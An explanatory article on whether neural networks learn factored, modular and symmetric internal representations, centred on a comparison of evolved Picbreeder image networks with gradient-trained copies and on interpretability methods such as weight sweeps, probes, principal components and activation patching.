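# Symmetry and separable parts in what neural networks learn: when trained networks factor their representations

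## What it means for a network to represent parts

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such networks recognise faces, write text and draw pictures, and anyone can judge that work by comparing the outputs with the right answers. Research on learned representations examines how the networks work inside. One of its questions is whether a trained network's internal computation has a structure similar to that of the thing it processes. For example, if an object has parts or looks the same in a mirror, does the computation have matching parts or a matching symmetry?

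A network can draw an apple with the body, stem and background all in the right places and colours without having a separate part that handles the stem. The stem may be the sum of hundreds of small contributions, each of which also shapes the body and the background, so that no setting inside the network would lengthen the stem without changing the rest. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same apple, one with separate machinery for the stem and one without.

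### Units, weights and activity

The basic element of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input, each later layer works on the activations of the one before, and the last layer gives the output. The architecture (how many layers, how many units, which unit feeds which) usually stays fixed while the weights change.

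Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores how far the outputs lie from the targets; for a picture, the loss can be the average squared error in colour over all the pixels. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight $w$, how the loss $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

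Here $\eta$ is the step size. The procedure repeats this update many times, 100,000 in the case of the apple. Kumar and colleagues call gradient descent "conventional" when it trains a fixed architecture towards one fixed objective. They leave open whether gradient descent in some other role would give different results.

In its plain form, the loss depends only on the network's outputs and the targets. Two networks that draw the same apple therefore get the same score, regardless of what their middle layers compute.

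The standard way to describe a layer's activity is with a table. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as a matrix with one row for each of $N$ inputs and one column for each of the layer's $D$ units. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's response to every input. The representation is the entire table, so we learn little about it from the response to a single input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same idea as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each possible input.

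For most networks the table can only be a sample, since nobody can list every sentence or every photograph. The apple network's table is complete. The network takes the coordinates of one pixel and returns that pixel's colour, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 inputs. A column of the table, laid out as a grid, shows one unit's activation at every pixel. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) calls this picture an activation map.

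Researchers can have a complete table of a network's activations and still not understand it. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that each neuron in a language model performs simple arithmetic and that researchers can record every activation, yet they can't explain why the arithmetic produces the behaviour they observe. They can't infer the representations from outputs alone either, because two models that behave alike may have dissimilar representations, as Klabunde and colleagues note.

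The word "representation" means more in philosophy than in engineering, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, warn against sliding from one meaning to the other. Engineers mean an internal encoding that the model can use. Philosophers usually require more than a correlation between an internal state and some feature of the world. If a horse in bad light triggers the same activity as a dog, correlation alone can't settle whether that activity stands for dogs or for dogs-and-dim-horses. The engineering sense is enough for asking about an apple's stem, but the warning still matters in practice, because a unit might be active exactly where the stem is while nothing later in the network uses it. Changing or deleting something inside the network and observing the output therefore gives better evidence than a suggestive activation map.

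### Four properties, four tests

Kumar and colleagues describe good and bad representations with two pairs of words. A concept is unified when one mechanism handles it wherever it applies, and fractured when several disconnected mechanisms do the same job in different contexts. A representation is factored when independent things can vary independently, and entangled when they drag each other along. Two more words, modular and symmetric, turn up in the same discussions, often as if all four came to the same thing. Each has its own test:

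- Unified: alter the mechanism where it serves one context, and see whether its work changes in the other contexts as well.
- Factored: change one thing in the representation, such as the angle of the stem, and see whether everything else stays put.
- Modular: delete one group of units or weights, and see whether the other groups keep working.
- Symmetric: mirror the input, and see whether the activity stays the same or changes in a fixed, predictable way.

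Kumar and colleagues illustrate fracture with a network that has one set of machinery for sums in calculus and another for sums in physics. Both give right answers, but if further training on calculus finds a better way to add, sums in physics don't improve. They illustrate entanglement with an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage behind, so it can't change one without the other. They expect fracture and entanglement to occur together, and perhaps they usually do, but the definitions don't require it. The cases where one occurs without the other are the best reason for keeping four separate terms.

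A representation can be factored without being modular. Suppose a layer has to carry two independent quantities, the stem's angle $a$ and the body's width $b$. The tidy arrangement gives each its own unit. Another arrangement mixes them:

$$u_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Now both units respond to both quantities, so neither unit appears to represent just one of them, and deleting either unit damages both quantities. Both can still be recovered, since $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ equals $a$ and $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ equals $b$. The next layer computes weighted sums anyway, so it can read off either one. Raising both units by the same amount swings the stem without changing the width of the body. Geometrically, the second arrangement is the first one rotated and reflected, and the same construction works for a thousand units. *Neural networks are more modular than single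 neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) makes this argument in general form, showing that a dense rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron and leave them as separable as before.

Saha and colleagues call such a network modular at the level of subspaces, where a subspace is a set of weighted combinations of units. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it gives one name to two findings. It is clearer to keep "modular" for groups of units or weights and to say "factored" when the independence holds along some set of directions, regardless of which units those directions involve. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) traces back to the 1980s the contrast between "local" coding, in which a concept has its own neuron, and "distributed" coding, in which a concept has its own pattern across many neurons.

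Researchers on image models often use a stricter definition of "factored". Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, call a representation linearly factored when the vector for a combination is the sum of the vectors for its parts, so that "red square" is the vector for red plus the vector for square. With ten colours and ten shapes, this additive code needs only twenty vectors, while giving each combination its own unrelated vector would take a hundred.

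A network can also be modular without being unified. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to take four numbers and output $a+b$ and $c+d$, each modulo 100. They then froze the weights and searched for the subset needed for $a+b$ alone. When they removed that subset from a feedforward network, accuracy on $a+b$ fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on $c+d$ stayed at 94%. In an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several time steps, the figures were 2% and 100%. The networks passed this deletion test for modularity because they had learned addition separately for each pair of numbers.

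The two sums had separate input units and separate output units, which favours separate weights from the start. Csordás and colleagues chose this arrangement on purpose. They reasoned that sending numbers to the right place should be easier to learn than addition, so a network with any tendency to reuse weights should have learned to add once and routed both pairs through the same adder. They also presented the pairs one at a time, because a feedforward network can't share an adder between two sums that it must do at the same instant. The network still learned two adders. The experiment is small and the networks are old designs, but the result is enough to show that "modular" and "unified" are different properties.

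The same thing can happen in large language models with a mixture-of-experts design, where a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called "experts". When pieces of text sent to different experts require the same knowledge, several experts may each learn it separately, according to *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). The DeepSeekMoE model family counters this with a few shared experts that are active for every input.

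"Modular" can describe either a network's wiring or its division of labour. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied the connections between subnetworks and reports that a network can be fairly modular in its wiring yet have almost no division of labour. Sparse connections between two halves do not force them to do different things unless the connections are very sparse. Wiring is therefore weak evidence of a division of labour, which is why the deletion test above measures function.

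A network's units can be symmetric without representing parts separately. If a picture-drawing network receives the distance from the vertical midline, $|x|$, instead of the horizontal coordinate $x$, every unit responds identically to the left and right sides, however the network is trained, because both sides produce the same input. Each unit could still mix stem, body and background. A network can also draw a symmetric butterfly or skull while most of its units show no symmetry.

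### What counts as emergent

The network that receives $|x|$ is symmetric only because someone made it so. The claim that structure emerges is more interesting, but people call almost any surprise "emergent". Here, structure is emergent if nobody built it into the architecture or named it in the objective. Saha and colleagues similarly divide research on modularity into work on networks with explicit routing or other built-in divisions and work on whether networks become modular without them.

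Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) give a clean example in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel, whose combined outputs at each step determined one of 432 numbered tokens. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next token from the token numbers alone. Nothing in the input marked a token as a combination of five outputs, the architecture wasn't divided into five parts, and the loss measured only prediction error. If five separate parts appear inside such a network, they must therefore have come from training.

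Other cases are less clear. Sheppard and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards activity which a second network can easily compress. Nothing in that term specifies butterflies, mirrors or wings, so the particular symmetry that results is in a sense a discovery. But the term does reward regularity, and a sceptic could fairly say that the symmetry is just what the training rewarded. The better-organised apple is unclear for a different reason. It comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. Nobody specified symmetry there either, but people do like symmetric things, and some units in those networks use a bell-shaped activation function that is itself symmetric about zero.

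Training conditions such as noise, a varied dataset or a particular number of layers may make structure more likely without specifying it. Structure that appears under these conditions still counts as emergent.

### Three answers in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of emergent structure appears, and they give three answers. The dispute has been hard to settle partly because the answers are based on different networks and, to some extent, on different properties among the four above.

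One answer is that training on rich data produces factored representations. Huh and colleagues argue more generally that models should converge on a shared representation of the world that generated their data. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so each added task narrows the options. Larger models are better able to find the remaining options, and deep networks favour simple solutions, which keeps a large model from settling on a needlessly complicated one. However, this argument concerns agreement between models, and two models could agree on an entangled representation. The claim has also narrowed since 2024. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for similarity that arises by chance in large models, and the growth of agreement with scale then largely disappeared from several global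 measures. It remained in local measures of whether two models pick the same nearest neighbours for an input. Shai and colleagues address parts directly, arguing that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring, strong enough to show early in training even where a factored representation predicts slightly worse.

Kumar and colleagues answer that conventional training tends to miss such structure. They use the term "representational optimism" for the opposing hope that good representations develop on their own as data and computing power grow. They hypothesise that a network optimised directly for a fixed objective ends up with a fractured and entangled representation, which its excellent outputs conceal. They do not blame gradient descent itself, and they expect evolutionary methods with a single fixed target to have the same problem. They expect the

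 harm to appear when a network has to generalise from little data, create something new or learn a further task. For example, a network might draw a good apple without representing the stem separately, but it would then be hard to lengthen only the stem. Sheppard and colleagues restated the case in November 2026, objecting to the common assumption that a network with a low loss must have a good representation.

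The remaining answer is that the structure appears only under particular conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, worked with the same sort of picture-drawing networks as Kumar and colleagues. They found reusable, meaningful parts only within a narrow range of depths, and only when the right connections remained after pruning. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that noise that depends on a unit's own activity led networks to become modular when the task itself was modular. Uselis and colleagues found that the variety of the data mattered. More images of the same combinations did not help their vision models handle new ones, but a wider variety of combinations did, and linearly factored representations appeared only when that variety was high. Their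 result partly supports the optimists, since it shows that sufficiently varied data can produce the structure.

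## Two networks that draw the same picture

The case against representational optimism relies heavily on three small pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. For each picture, Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that have the same layers and kinds of unit, and whose outputs look almost identical. One network came from Picbreeder, the picture-breeding website. The other started from random weights and learned the finished picture by gradient descent. They call the internal structure of the Picbreeder networks a *unified factored representation* and that of the trained copies a *fractured entangled representation*.

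### How coordinates become a picture

All of these networks are compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. Stanley, who later worked with Kumar on the skull comparison, proposed them in the 2006 paper *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* as a simplified model of how embryos grow. In an embryo, chemicals spread from particular places, and their concentration at each cell helps determine what the cell becomes. A CPPN leaves out the chemistry and takes the coordinates of each point directly as input.

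In Picbreeder's version, the network takes a pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$ (each from −1 to 1), its scaled distance from the centre, $d = 1.4\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, and a constant 1. It outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel draws the picture, at any resolution.

Most neural networks use the same activation function almost everywhere. A CPPN mixes several. Sine and cosine produce stripes and other repetition, S-shaped curves act as soft switches, and the identity function passes a value on unchanged. Symmetry comes from a bell-shaped curve, the Gaussian:

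$$g(z) = 2e^{-z^2} - 1, \qquad g(-z) = g(z)$$

A unit that applies $g$ to $x$ has an activation map with a vertical band down the middle, fading equally to the left and right. If later units receive the horizontal position only through $g(x)$ and $d$, they all have mirror-symmetric maps whatever their weights are, as in the network that receives $|x|$. The network therefore needs to establish the symmetry only once. A weak extra connection from $x$ can then make the two sides slightly different.

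These functions make regular patterns likely, but they don't guarantee a picture of anything. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) shows a sample of CPPNs that evolved under random selection, and their patterns are orderly but resemble nothing in particular. Many of the random patterns that Stanley started from weren't symmetric, but when he selected for symmetry by hand, it appeared within three generations in all 20 runs.

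### Breeding without a target

An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) grows the networks. It starts with very small ones and produces offspring with random changes, which can shift a weight, connect two units, or insert a new unit into an existing connection. Picbreeder has no mutation that deletes anything, so its networks tend to grow from generation to generation. NEAT also numbers each new piece of network, and all descendants inherit that number. These numbers let it line up two parents with different wiring and combine them. The original algorithm sorted networks into species to give new designs time to develop, but Picbreeder left this out because its users chose which networks would reproduce.

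A Picbreeder user saw 15 pictures at a time and selected between one and 14 of them. The program then mated and mutated the networks that generated the chosen pictures to fill the next screen. A user who liked a result could publish it, and anyone else could "branch" it by continuing to breed from it. Secretan and colleagues report that the site opened in August 2007 and held more than 7,500 published pictures three years later. Branching allowed lineages to run for far more generations than one person would have had the patience to breed. The average published picture had about 151 generations of ancestors, and its network had about 50 nodes and 147 connections.

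The skull, the butterfly and the apple all came out of this process.

### Giving both networks the same architecture

An evolved network is awkward to train because its wiring is irregular, with connections that jump over several layers. Kumar and colleagues first kept the skull network's original wiring, randomised its weights and trained it to draw the skull again. All three attempts got stuck and failed to reproduce the picture.

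They therefore converted each evolved network into an ordinary dense one, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer and no connection skips a layer. In this conversion, which they call layerisation, they sorted the units so that each comes after the units that feed it, and put those that can run in parallel into the same layer. They then found the last layer that uses each unit's value and added identity units to carry the value forward to that layer. If a unit in layer 2 feeds one in layer 7, for example, identity units in layers 3 to 6 pass its value along. Connections that the evolved network lacked became weights of zero. The dense network performs exactly the same computation as the original and draws the same picture.

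Layerisation makes training possible, and it also guarantees that the architecture can represent the evolved solution, since one setting of its weights is that solution. If training ends up somewhere else, the reason cannot be that the network was too small or lacked the right activation functions.

For the trained copy, they kept the dense architecture, drew new random weights and trained the network to match the picture at 256 by 256 pixels, minimizing the average squared error. Training ran for 100,000 steps with a step size of 0.003, or 0.0003 for the apple. Every step used the whole picture, so the only randomness was in the initial weights. The paper still calls the method *stochastic* gradient descent throughout, a name that normally refers to random samples of the data.

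This loss adds up the errors of separate pixels. No term links the pixel at $(x, y)$ with its mirror image at $(-x, y)$, so computing the two sides in unrelated ways does not itself raise the loss.

### What the activation maps look like

In the evolved skull network, mirror symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Kumar and colleagues identify separate units for the overall shape of the skull and for the eyes, nose and mouth. The skull isn't perfectly symmetric, and they don't think it has to be. A human body has its heart on one side, but its left and right arms still come from the same set of genes.

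The retrained skull network's maps are a patchwork, with fine, high-frequency patterns that look little like a skull. Its output is symmetric, but none of its 12 hidden layers represents the two sides as mirror images.

They also point out that the evolved skull network has only 24 distinct activation maps, far fewer than the retrained one. This number deserves less weight than the symmetry, because layerisation fills the dense network with copies, which add units without adding maps. Nothing makes a network that starts from random weights copy values from layer to layer, so it would probably have many more distinct maps even if its computation were well organised.

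The butterfly shows much the same contrast. In the evolved network, the symmetry again comes early, and the network encodes each wing feature once for both sides. The retrained network encodes the left and right wings separately, combining many small patterns. Sheppard and colleagues have since recreated the butterfly result, though two of them, Lehman and Stanley, also worked on the original.

The apple is the best example of factoring, because its parts differ and mirror symmetry can't explain their separation. The evolved network has separate units for the background, the body and the stem. It computes the body and the stem separately in the early layers and combines them later. In the retrained network, nearly every unit affects every part of the image, and the same units produce both the stem and the body.

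### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues also altered the networks and watched the output, using weight sweeps. A weight sweep takes one weight, moves it through a range of values while all the others stay fixed, and redraws the picture at each value. If $f_w$ is the picture that the network draws with weights $w$, and $e_i$ stands for a change to weight $i$ alone, the sweep is the series of pictures

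$$f_{w + t e_i} \quad \text{as } t \text{ varies}$$

A sweep that widens both wings together is evidence of unification, and one that moves only the stem is evidence of factoring.

In the evolved skull network, individual weights produce changes that are easy to name. One controls only how far the mouth opens vertically. Sweeping weights in the evolved butterfly network changes the image in recognisable ways and keeps it symmetric. The evolved apple network has weights that control the background, body and stem independently. One of these only swings the stem around the top of the apple.

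Most sweeps of the retrained networks distort the picture and break its symmetry. The more revealing sweeps come close to a useful control. One weight in the retrained apple network changes the apple's size, but it also changes the stem. Another sweep changes the colours of the stem and background together.

If every unit in a layer has a symmetric map, no change to a later weight can break the symmetry. The evolved networks approximate this arrangement, so their symmetry should be robust. The retrained networks appear to have lopsided hidden maps, whose contributions must cancel each other to produce a symmetric output. Training has tuned the weights to make them cancel, so the symmetry should be fragile, because changing one weight upsets the cancellation.

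Deciding which changes count as meaningful takes judgement. For example, sweeping one weight makes the evolved skull wink. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that winking breaks the symmetry, but they regard it as an orderly change that leaves most of the symmetry intact. That description seems fair, but under a strict test of unification the wink would count against the network, since a weight that closes one eye evidently doesn't serve both. Someone who expected the retrained network to be well organised might have described some of its distortions just as generously.

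They also chose which sweeps to display. They say they tried to show both kinds of network in their best light while keeping the examples representative of most sweeps, and they have released the full set for all three pictures, so readers can check the selection. The paper doesn't give a summary statistic for the full set, such as the share of sweeps that keep the butterfly symmetric, though mirror symmetry at least would be easy to measure.

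### Unusual units, or the wrong directions

Kumar and colleagues repeated the training for all three pictures with networks that use only ReLU, a standard activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, and the disorder remained. This suggests that the disorder doesn't depend on the earlier retrained networks' unusual layers, which mix sines, Gaussians and S-curves and which gradient descent may handle badly. In the ReLU skull network, many maps have a recognisable skull shape overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancel by the time they reach the output.

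This check rules out the mixture of functions as the sole cause. But it also removes the Gaussian, which is the easiest way to produce symmetry, so the task was harder for the ReLU networks than for the evolved ones. The main comparison avoids this problem because the retrained networks had the same Gaussian units available.

A more serious worry is that the retrained networks may be well organised, but along directions that don't line up with any single unit, as in the rotated code for the stem's angle and the body's width. The next section discusses the general problem of choosing directions. For the skull, Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

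They began with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activity varies most from pixel to pixel. They then drew an activation map for each direction instead of each unit. These maps looked slightly more organised than the unit maps, but far less organised than those of the evolved skull. They acknowledge that this tries only one of many possible sets of directions. Principal components are chosen by how much variation they capture, and a small part such as a stem could easily account for little of it.

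Their other check doesn't depend on finding the right directions. They picked a layer at random, picked a random column of its weight matrix and moved the whole column along a random direction. To see why this helps, write $h$ for a layer's activity and $W$ for the weights that read it, with one column for each receiving unit. For any rotation $Q$,

$$W^\top h = (QW)^\top (Qh)$$

so a network with activity $Qh$ and weights $QW$ passes on exactly the same values. Changing a single entry of $QW$ amounts to moving one column of $W$ along some unit vector $u$:

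$$W \leftarrow W + t\, u\, e_j^\top$$

Choosing $u$ at random is therefore like choosing a random rotation and then sweeping one weight. The evolved network still changed in meaningful ways that respected its symmetry, and the retrained network still produced meaningless distortions. (Kumar and colleagues describe these as sweeps of the skull in their text and as sweeps of the butterfly in a caption.)

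This check is fairly strong evidence about symmetry. If all the units in a layer had symmetric maps, every weighted combination of them would be symmetric too, as would the effect of moving along any direction, and rotating the layer wouldn't change that. So if random combinations break the symmetry, there is no set of directions in which the whole layer is symmetric.

Random sweeps are much weaker evidence about factoring. Suppose the retrained apple had one hidden direction for the stem and another for the body. A random direction would almost certainly contain some of both, so a random sweep would change both parts, as it would in an entangled network. Random sweeps therefore can't rule out a few directions that each control one part, among many that mix them. To rule those out, one would have to search for a direction that changes only the stem and fail to find one.

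### How common good controls were on Picbreeder

Kumar and colleagues say that factored controls were "commonplace" on Picbreeder, which would mean the three pictures were not just lucky finds among thousands. They cite *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017). Stanley and Clune also worked on the skull comparison. Canalisation, a term from biology, is the way a genome can make some kinds of variation easy and others rare. People differ a good deal in leg length, for example, but seldom have one leg much longer than the other.

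Huizinga and colleagues built a tool for sweeping the connections of a Picbreeder network and labelled each connection by what it did to the picture. They varied each weight from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1, with finer steps where necessary. They ignored background changes that appeared only when a weight was far from its original value, reasoning that almost any connection disturbs the background if pushed far enough. This is reasonable for studying small mutations, but it makes the controls look cleaner than they would over the full range.

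The main example is a picture its maker called "Spotlight Casting Shadow". Some connections change only the object's size, some only its shadow, and some only the spotlight's size or position. Others make the object and its shadow grow or shrink together, as they would if the object cast the shadow. No connection changes the object and the spotlight without also changing the shadow. The wiring explains this pattern. One group of connections affects the object and the shadow together, and it feeds two smaller groups that affect one each. The spotlight has its own group, and no part of the network combines only the object and the spotlight.

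They then labelled the 12 pictures that users had branched most often and found at least some connections with a single, nameable effect in every one. The number and quality of these controls varied. CPPNs don't produce them automatically. For example, a viewer can easily make out the eye, snout, head and water in a picture called "Dolphin", yet most connections in its network change all of them at once.

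The evidence for "commonplace" comes from 13 of the 9,585 networks then in the Picbreeder database. Huizinga and colleagues picked the spotlight because it seemed to have distinct parts, and the other 12 because they had the most published descendants. They treat the number of descendants as partly a measure of how readily a picture can vary in interesting ways, so choosing pictures with the most descendants favours networks with good controls. The sample is good evidence that the skull and the apple aren't isolated cases, but we can learn little from it about the typical Picbreeder network.

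Some controls also lasted for many generations. Because NEAT numbers its connections, Huizinga and colleagues could follow one connection down a lineage. In a picture of a doorknob, it altered only the keyhole. In the spotlight picture, 61 generations later, it altered only the size of the object, and 35 generations after that, it altered only the figure of a standing man. If controls survive like this, they don't have to arise often to become widespread.

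For the whole database, the researchers needed a measure that a computer could calculate, so they measured the wiring. Their modularity score is the share of connections that fall within groups, minus the share expected by chance. For each network, they grew ten random ones from the same parent, with the same numbers of nodes and connections, and compared the scores. The Picbreeder networks were more modular, but the median difference was only 0.0039. More modular networks also had more descendants, but the correlation was only 0.026, which accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation. With thousands of networks, effects this small can be statistically significant and still matter very little.

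They take these results as support for a link between modular wiring and success on the site. The effects look too small to explain much about how the pictures vary. Some networks with low modularity scores still had good controls, so here too a network can be factored without being modular.

### Judging by eye, and a dataset of one picture

Huizinga and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are subjective. They explain that counting the pixels a weight affects wouldn't identify good changes, because a useful, well-organised change, such as moving a whole object across the picture, can affect many pixels, while a useless one, such as a small smudge across the edges of two objects, can affect few. To test their own judgement, they paid online workers who didn't know the hypothesis to label the spotlight network's connections, with at least 30 labels for each connection. The workers' labels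 were similar to theirs. Repeating this for other pictures was too expensive, so the check covers only one network, whose parts are unusually distinct.

A blind comparison of this sort between the evolved and retrained skulls would be useful. Do and colleagues offer a somewhat more objective test on the same three pictures. They alter each nonzero weight in turn and ask a vision-language model whether the result still shows, say, a skull. The score is the fraction of weights for which the answer is yes. This test doesn't rely on the researcher's judgment of the images, but it measures something slightly different, because a weight passes if it has no visible effect, or if it changes the stem and the body together but the apple still looks like an apple.

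In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, Stanley replies to critics who object to judging networks by eye. He says some of them accept that the retrained networks look terrible but suggest that the apparent mess might be good in some way people don't understand. He finds this implausible because, he argues, keeping separate things separate helps almost everywhere, from engineering to evolution. This argument from other fields may well be right, but showing that it holds for these networks would take a different experiment, such as giving both skull networks a new face to learn and counting the steps each one needs.

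In the same interview for The Jim Rutt Show, Stanley explains that he and his colleagues first noticed the strange contrast between the networks and then came up with the hypothesis to make sense of it. There is nothing wrong with that, but it means the pictures that suggested the hypothesis are also the main evidence for it. The pictures also come from a narrow source. Secretan and colleagues report that ten people, about 2% of the registered users, published more than half of the site's top-rated pictures. Because every target was the output of an evolved CPPN, a compact and orderly solution was bound to exist. A photograph of a real apple might have no such solution in a network of this size.

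The two networks also had very different histories. The retrained network was trained on the colours of one finished picture. The evolved network descends from a long line of networks that drew other pictures, and at every generation a person chose which variations to keep. Those choices carried information about which changes people find sensible, which the retrained network never received. A later section covers which part of this difference matters and whether other kinds of training can change the result.

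Kumar and colleagues defend using a single picture by treating the skull as a stand-in for the complete behaviour of a much larger model. This fits their central finding, that two networks can give all the same answers and still be organised differently. It works less well as a model of learning from data. The skull network trained on every pixel it would have to draw, so it faced no new cases, and it had only one skull from which to learn how skulls vary. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it would eventually start to represent their common symmetry once rather than separately for each skull.

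## How to find the parts: units, directions and weights

Suppose a layer has two units and must carry two quantities, an object's size $s$ and the angle $t$ at which it stands. Training might mix them, as in the earlier code for the stem's angle and the body's width:

$$u_1 = s+t, \qquad u_2 = s-t$$

Each unit mixes $s$ and $t$, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them again, because half the sum of the units is $s$ and half their difference is $t$.

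A basis is a set of axes for describing a layer's activity. The basis problem is that the axes defined by individual units may not be the ones that separate the parts, so someone who looks only at units can miss a real part. Searching every possible direction can produce false parts instead, because a large layer has unlimited directions and something that looks like a part may be a product of the search method.

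To judge a basis, we need to know what varies independently in the world as well as what the units do. For example, a butterfly's left and right wing widths can be written as $m+d$ and $m-d$, where $m$ is the average width and $d$ is half the difference. Algebra alone doesn't determine whether the parts are the two widths or $m$ and $d$. If the wings vary separately, one unit per wing is a factored arrangement. If they nearly always widen together, $m$ is the more natural part, and the same arrangement spreads it across two units.

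### When single units are special

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions. A layer has no privileged basis if the network uses its activity only in weighted sums, because we can rotate the activity, undo the rotation in the next weights and get the same outputs. This is true of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. An activation function such as ReLU creates a privileged basis because it acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activity before this step changes the result.

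*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports a direct test using new activation functions that single out axes other than the units. After training, the networks' activity clustered around those axes. So when activity aligns with individual units, the activation function is the cause.

Limits on activity can have a similar effect. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, point out that brain cells can't fire at negative rates and that firing uses energy. Together, these facts favour having each cell carry one quantity. Suppose $s$ and $t$ vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. If each unit carries one quantity, adding 1 to each keeps its activity from going negative, and the average squared activity of the two units totals 2.67. If the units carry $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s-t)/\sqrt{2}$, each needs $\sqrt{2}$ added instead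 of 1, and the total rises to 4.67.

Without the ban on negative activity, the penalty on squared activity is 0.67 for both arrangements, because rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged. This penalty alone therefore gives single units no advantage. A penalty on absolute activity, by contrast, depends on the basis. For these evenly spread quantities, it is slightly lower for the mixed arrangement than for separate units (0.94 against 1.00). If each quantity is usually zero and the two are rarely active together, it is about 1.4 times as high for the mixed arrangement as for separate units.

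Whittington and Dorrell note that separate units have an advantage over mixed units only when the joint range of the quantities is sufficiently square, meaning that extreme values of one can occur with extreme values of the other. If very large objects never appeared at extreme angles, the mixed units would need a smaller added constant, and their disadvantage could disappear.

The picture-drawing networks apply an activation function to each unit, so their unit axes are privileged, and activation maps are a reasonable place to start. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, usually along one direction. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units, but *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that they often don't.

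### Reading a layer without changing it

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a layer's activity can recover a chosen property. Researchers label a set of inputs, for example with the size of the object, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

predicts the label $y$ from the activity $h$. In the two-unit example, a probe for size would recover $s$ exactly, even though neither unit carries it alone.

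A successful probe shows that later layers could use the property, but not that they do. A probe can also miss differences between networks. A probe for stem pixels would probably succeed on the last hidden layer of the retrained apple network, because the output layer already computes the stem's colour from that layer by weighted sums, but it would succeed on the evolved network as well. Researchers also choose the label in advance, and if large objects in their data usually stand upright, a probe for size may rely partly on angle. A failed probe rules out only a linear readout of the property.

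Principal component analysis, which Kumar and colleagues tried on the retrained skull, finds the directions of greatest variation and needs no labels. If $s$ and $t$ vary independently, and $s$ varies more, the components separate them perfectly. If they vary equally, every direction in the example has the same variance, and the directions the method returns depend on chance. If size and angle rise and fall together in the data, the first component is a blend of the two. The method can therefore miss parts or impose false ones depending on the inputs, even when the network is the same. Whittington and Dorrell give an example from the brain's navigation system, where grid cells and place cells do different jobs but their activity looks very similar when projected onto a few principal components.

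Once researchers have a subspace for each of two quantities, they can measure the angles between the subspaces. If the columns of $A$ are an orthonormal basis for one subspace and the columns of $B$ are an orthonormal basis for the other, the singular values of $A^\top B$ are the cosines of these angles. When the subspaces are orthogonal, all the cosines are zero, and movement within one subspace has no component in the other.

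Near-right angles alone are weak evidence that a network separates two quantities, because random directions in a large layer are also nearly perpendicular. In a layer of 768 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04, in magnitude, so the measured angles need to be compared with those between random subspaces. Quantities can also be separable when their directions are far from perpendicular. Suppose size moves the activity of two units along $(1,0)$ and angle moves it along $(1,1)$. These directions are only 45 degrees apart, but the second unit gives the angle exactly, and subtracting it from the first gives the size.

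### Changing activity and watching the output

Ablation removes a unit or direction, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average, and measures the effect on the output. Activation patching copies activity from the network's run on one input into its run on another. If the two inputs differ only in size and the copied activity changes the size in the output, that activity carries information the network uses. Weight sweeps similarly intervene on weights instead of activity. These methods all give better evidence than a probe does that the network uses the information, but they still need the right basis.

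For example, suppose a researcher copies only $u_1$ from an object of size $s'$ into a run on an object of size $s$, with the angle $t$ the same in both. A later layer that recovers size and angle from the two units now gets

$$\text{size} = s + \frac{s'-s}{2}, \qquad \text{angle} = t + \frac{s'-s}{2}$$

The size moves only halfway, and the angle changes even though it was the same in both inputs, so the network appears entangled. Patching along the direction for size, which changes both units equally, would change the size fully and leave the angle unchanged.

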